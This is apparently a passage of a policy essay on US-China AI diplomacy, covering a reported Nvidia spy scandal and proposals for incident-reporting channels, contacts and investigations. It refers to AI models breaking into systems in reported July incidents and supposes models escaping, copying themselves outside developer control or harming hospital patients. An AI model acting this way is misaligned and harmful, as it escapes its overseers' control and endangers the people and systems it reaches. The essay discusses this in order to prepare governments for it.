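The spy scandal that led Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to resign in November tested whether such a scandal would spread to the AI talks. On October 29, The New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted him through Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that American officials suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. According to *AI and spies* (2026), Nvidia's board announced an investigation on November 8, after Jensen Huang admitted to an extramarital affair, and the news wiped out around $300 billion of the company's market value. He resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23.

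The evidence that Alice Huang was a spy remains disputed. Mollman (2026), in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, relays the Times's report that US intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, but warns that the order of events does not prove that she influenced Jensen Huang's views on selling chips to China. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026), the FBI has assessed that American intelligence does not show her to be a Chinese officer or asset. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion.

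Before the facts were certain, House members questioned Huang in private for more than eleven hours on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told the committee he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but insisted that the company had obeyed the law. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

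The scandal opened a policy window for chip controls rather than for AI cooperation. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips 18 days after the Times's report. It could move that fast because the problem was suddenly well known, both parties were angry, and the idea had been in a House bill since 2025. Supporters of AI cooperation had no comparable proposal ready in July.

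American officials kept the scandal out of the Shenzhen summit by not raising it. Ker Gibbs, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, had predicted that it would "be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). Trump also had a personal reason to play the scandal down, because he had allowed the chip sales that critics were now attacking. He called Huang's statement to the House "very truthful" and said Nvidia's chief should get back to business if all was well. A president who had campaigned against those sales might have canceled the summit, as Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing for more than four months in 2023 after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

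### What governments can prepare

The German Marshall Fund article, published before the September summit, argued that the two countries should build the channels they will need before the risks get harder to ignore. Four kinds of preparation would make a crisis more useful as an opening for cooperation.

Before a crisis, each government could draft a short agreement on the measure it would want next, such as a duty to report when a model escapes or a joint inquiry after a serious accident. Unofficial dialogues are a good place to write the first versions. In Washington, supporters of cooperation also need a bill ready with sponsors from both parties, or the hawks' bill will be the only one Congress can take up.

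Each side should name a diplomat and an engineer as contacts, with a deputy for both. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China's defense minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A phone line doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, but officials who already speak every month are more likely to pick up. The contacts should also do similar jobs, unlike the mismatched delegations that MacCarthy and Schonander describe at Geneva in 2024.

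The companies need contacts as well. If an American model escapes, its developer will probably know hours or days before the government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the proposed system.

**Definitions of an incident.** EconoTimes paraphrased Bessent as saying that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its" models. But it isn't clear whether China should send the warning if criminals in a third country use a Chinese model that anyone can download. A definition based on effects would be easier to apply. For example, the two sides could report any case in which a model enters computers that its operator had no right to enter, or copies itself outside its developer's control. They could test each definition on the July break-ins. A threshold of "national security" might have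 excluded the attack on Hugging Face because it is a private company.

To establish the cause of a crisis, investigators would have to find out which AI model acted, whose computers it ran on, and whether anyone had told it to do what it did. The last point matters most because it separates an accident from an attack. Companies should keep protected records of what their AI agents do, and the governments should agree beforehand on which records they would show each other and which experts could examine them.

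An early warning can help a great deal. Suppose that AI agents running in China damage an American water utility, and American officials initially think there is a 20 percent chance of a deliberate attack. Assume that China would send a prompt warning in 60 percent of accidents but in only 5 percent of attacks, where the warning would be a lie. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

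$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.02$$

If no warning arrives, it rises to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.4} \approx 0.37$$

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a danger that the channel itself creates. Once it exists, a government's silence looks suspicious, even if it is silent only because a company was slow to tell it what happened. Training companies to report quickly is therefore as important as setting up the channel.

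The first explanation of an accident can also be wrong. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave Western experts in Vienna a long and surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl. Their account put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 an international safety group revised that conclusion to give more weight to the reactor's design. An AI agreement should let investigators publish a preliminary finding and correct it later, without either government treating the correction as proof of bad faith.

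### The danger of waiting

Preparing for a crisis is sensible, but relying on one is risky because the first major AI accident may be impossible to reverse. Chernobyl spread radiation across Europe, but the reactor stayed in one place, and governments had five months to negotiate. An AI model that had copied itself onto thousands of computers, or helped someone release a dangerous virus, might not leave them that much time.

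The accident may also look like an attack. The summer's break-ins were politically easy to handle because American models did most of the damage that Americans heard about. If a Chinese model had broken into an American hospital and killed patients, many members of Congress would have wanted sanctions, and closer contact with Chinese laboratories would have been very hard to defend. Beijing would face the same problem if an American model did this in China.

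Supporters who openly wait for a disaster also confirm Johnson's suspicion that somebody benefits from creating one. They would do better to make modest proposals in quiet periods and use scheduled meetings such as the Miami summit, even though fewer people will be paying attention.

Governments that write agreements in a hurry can leave gaps that appear only later. The Chernobyl convention largely lets the country where an accident happens judge whether the radiation matters to its neighbors. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible, and no government reported an accident. The amounts over Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report.

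The 1963 hotline has held up much better. Its terms covered only the equipment and who would run it, so in 1971 the two governments could agree to make satellites the main link instead of the original cable and radio circuits without reopening a political argument, and the line outlasted the Soviet Union. An AI agreement made after an accident could similarly make the channel and its staff permanent, and put the definition of an incident in an annex that technical experts revise every six months. If the experts couldn't agree on a revision, the old definition should stay in force. Otherwise, opponents in either country could end the reporting by blocking the next meeting.
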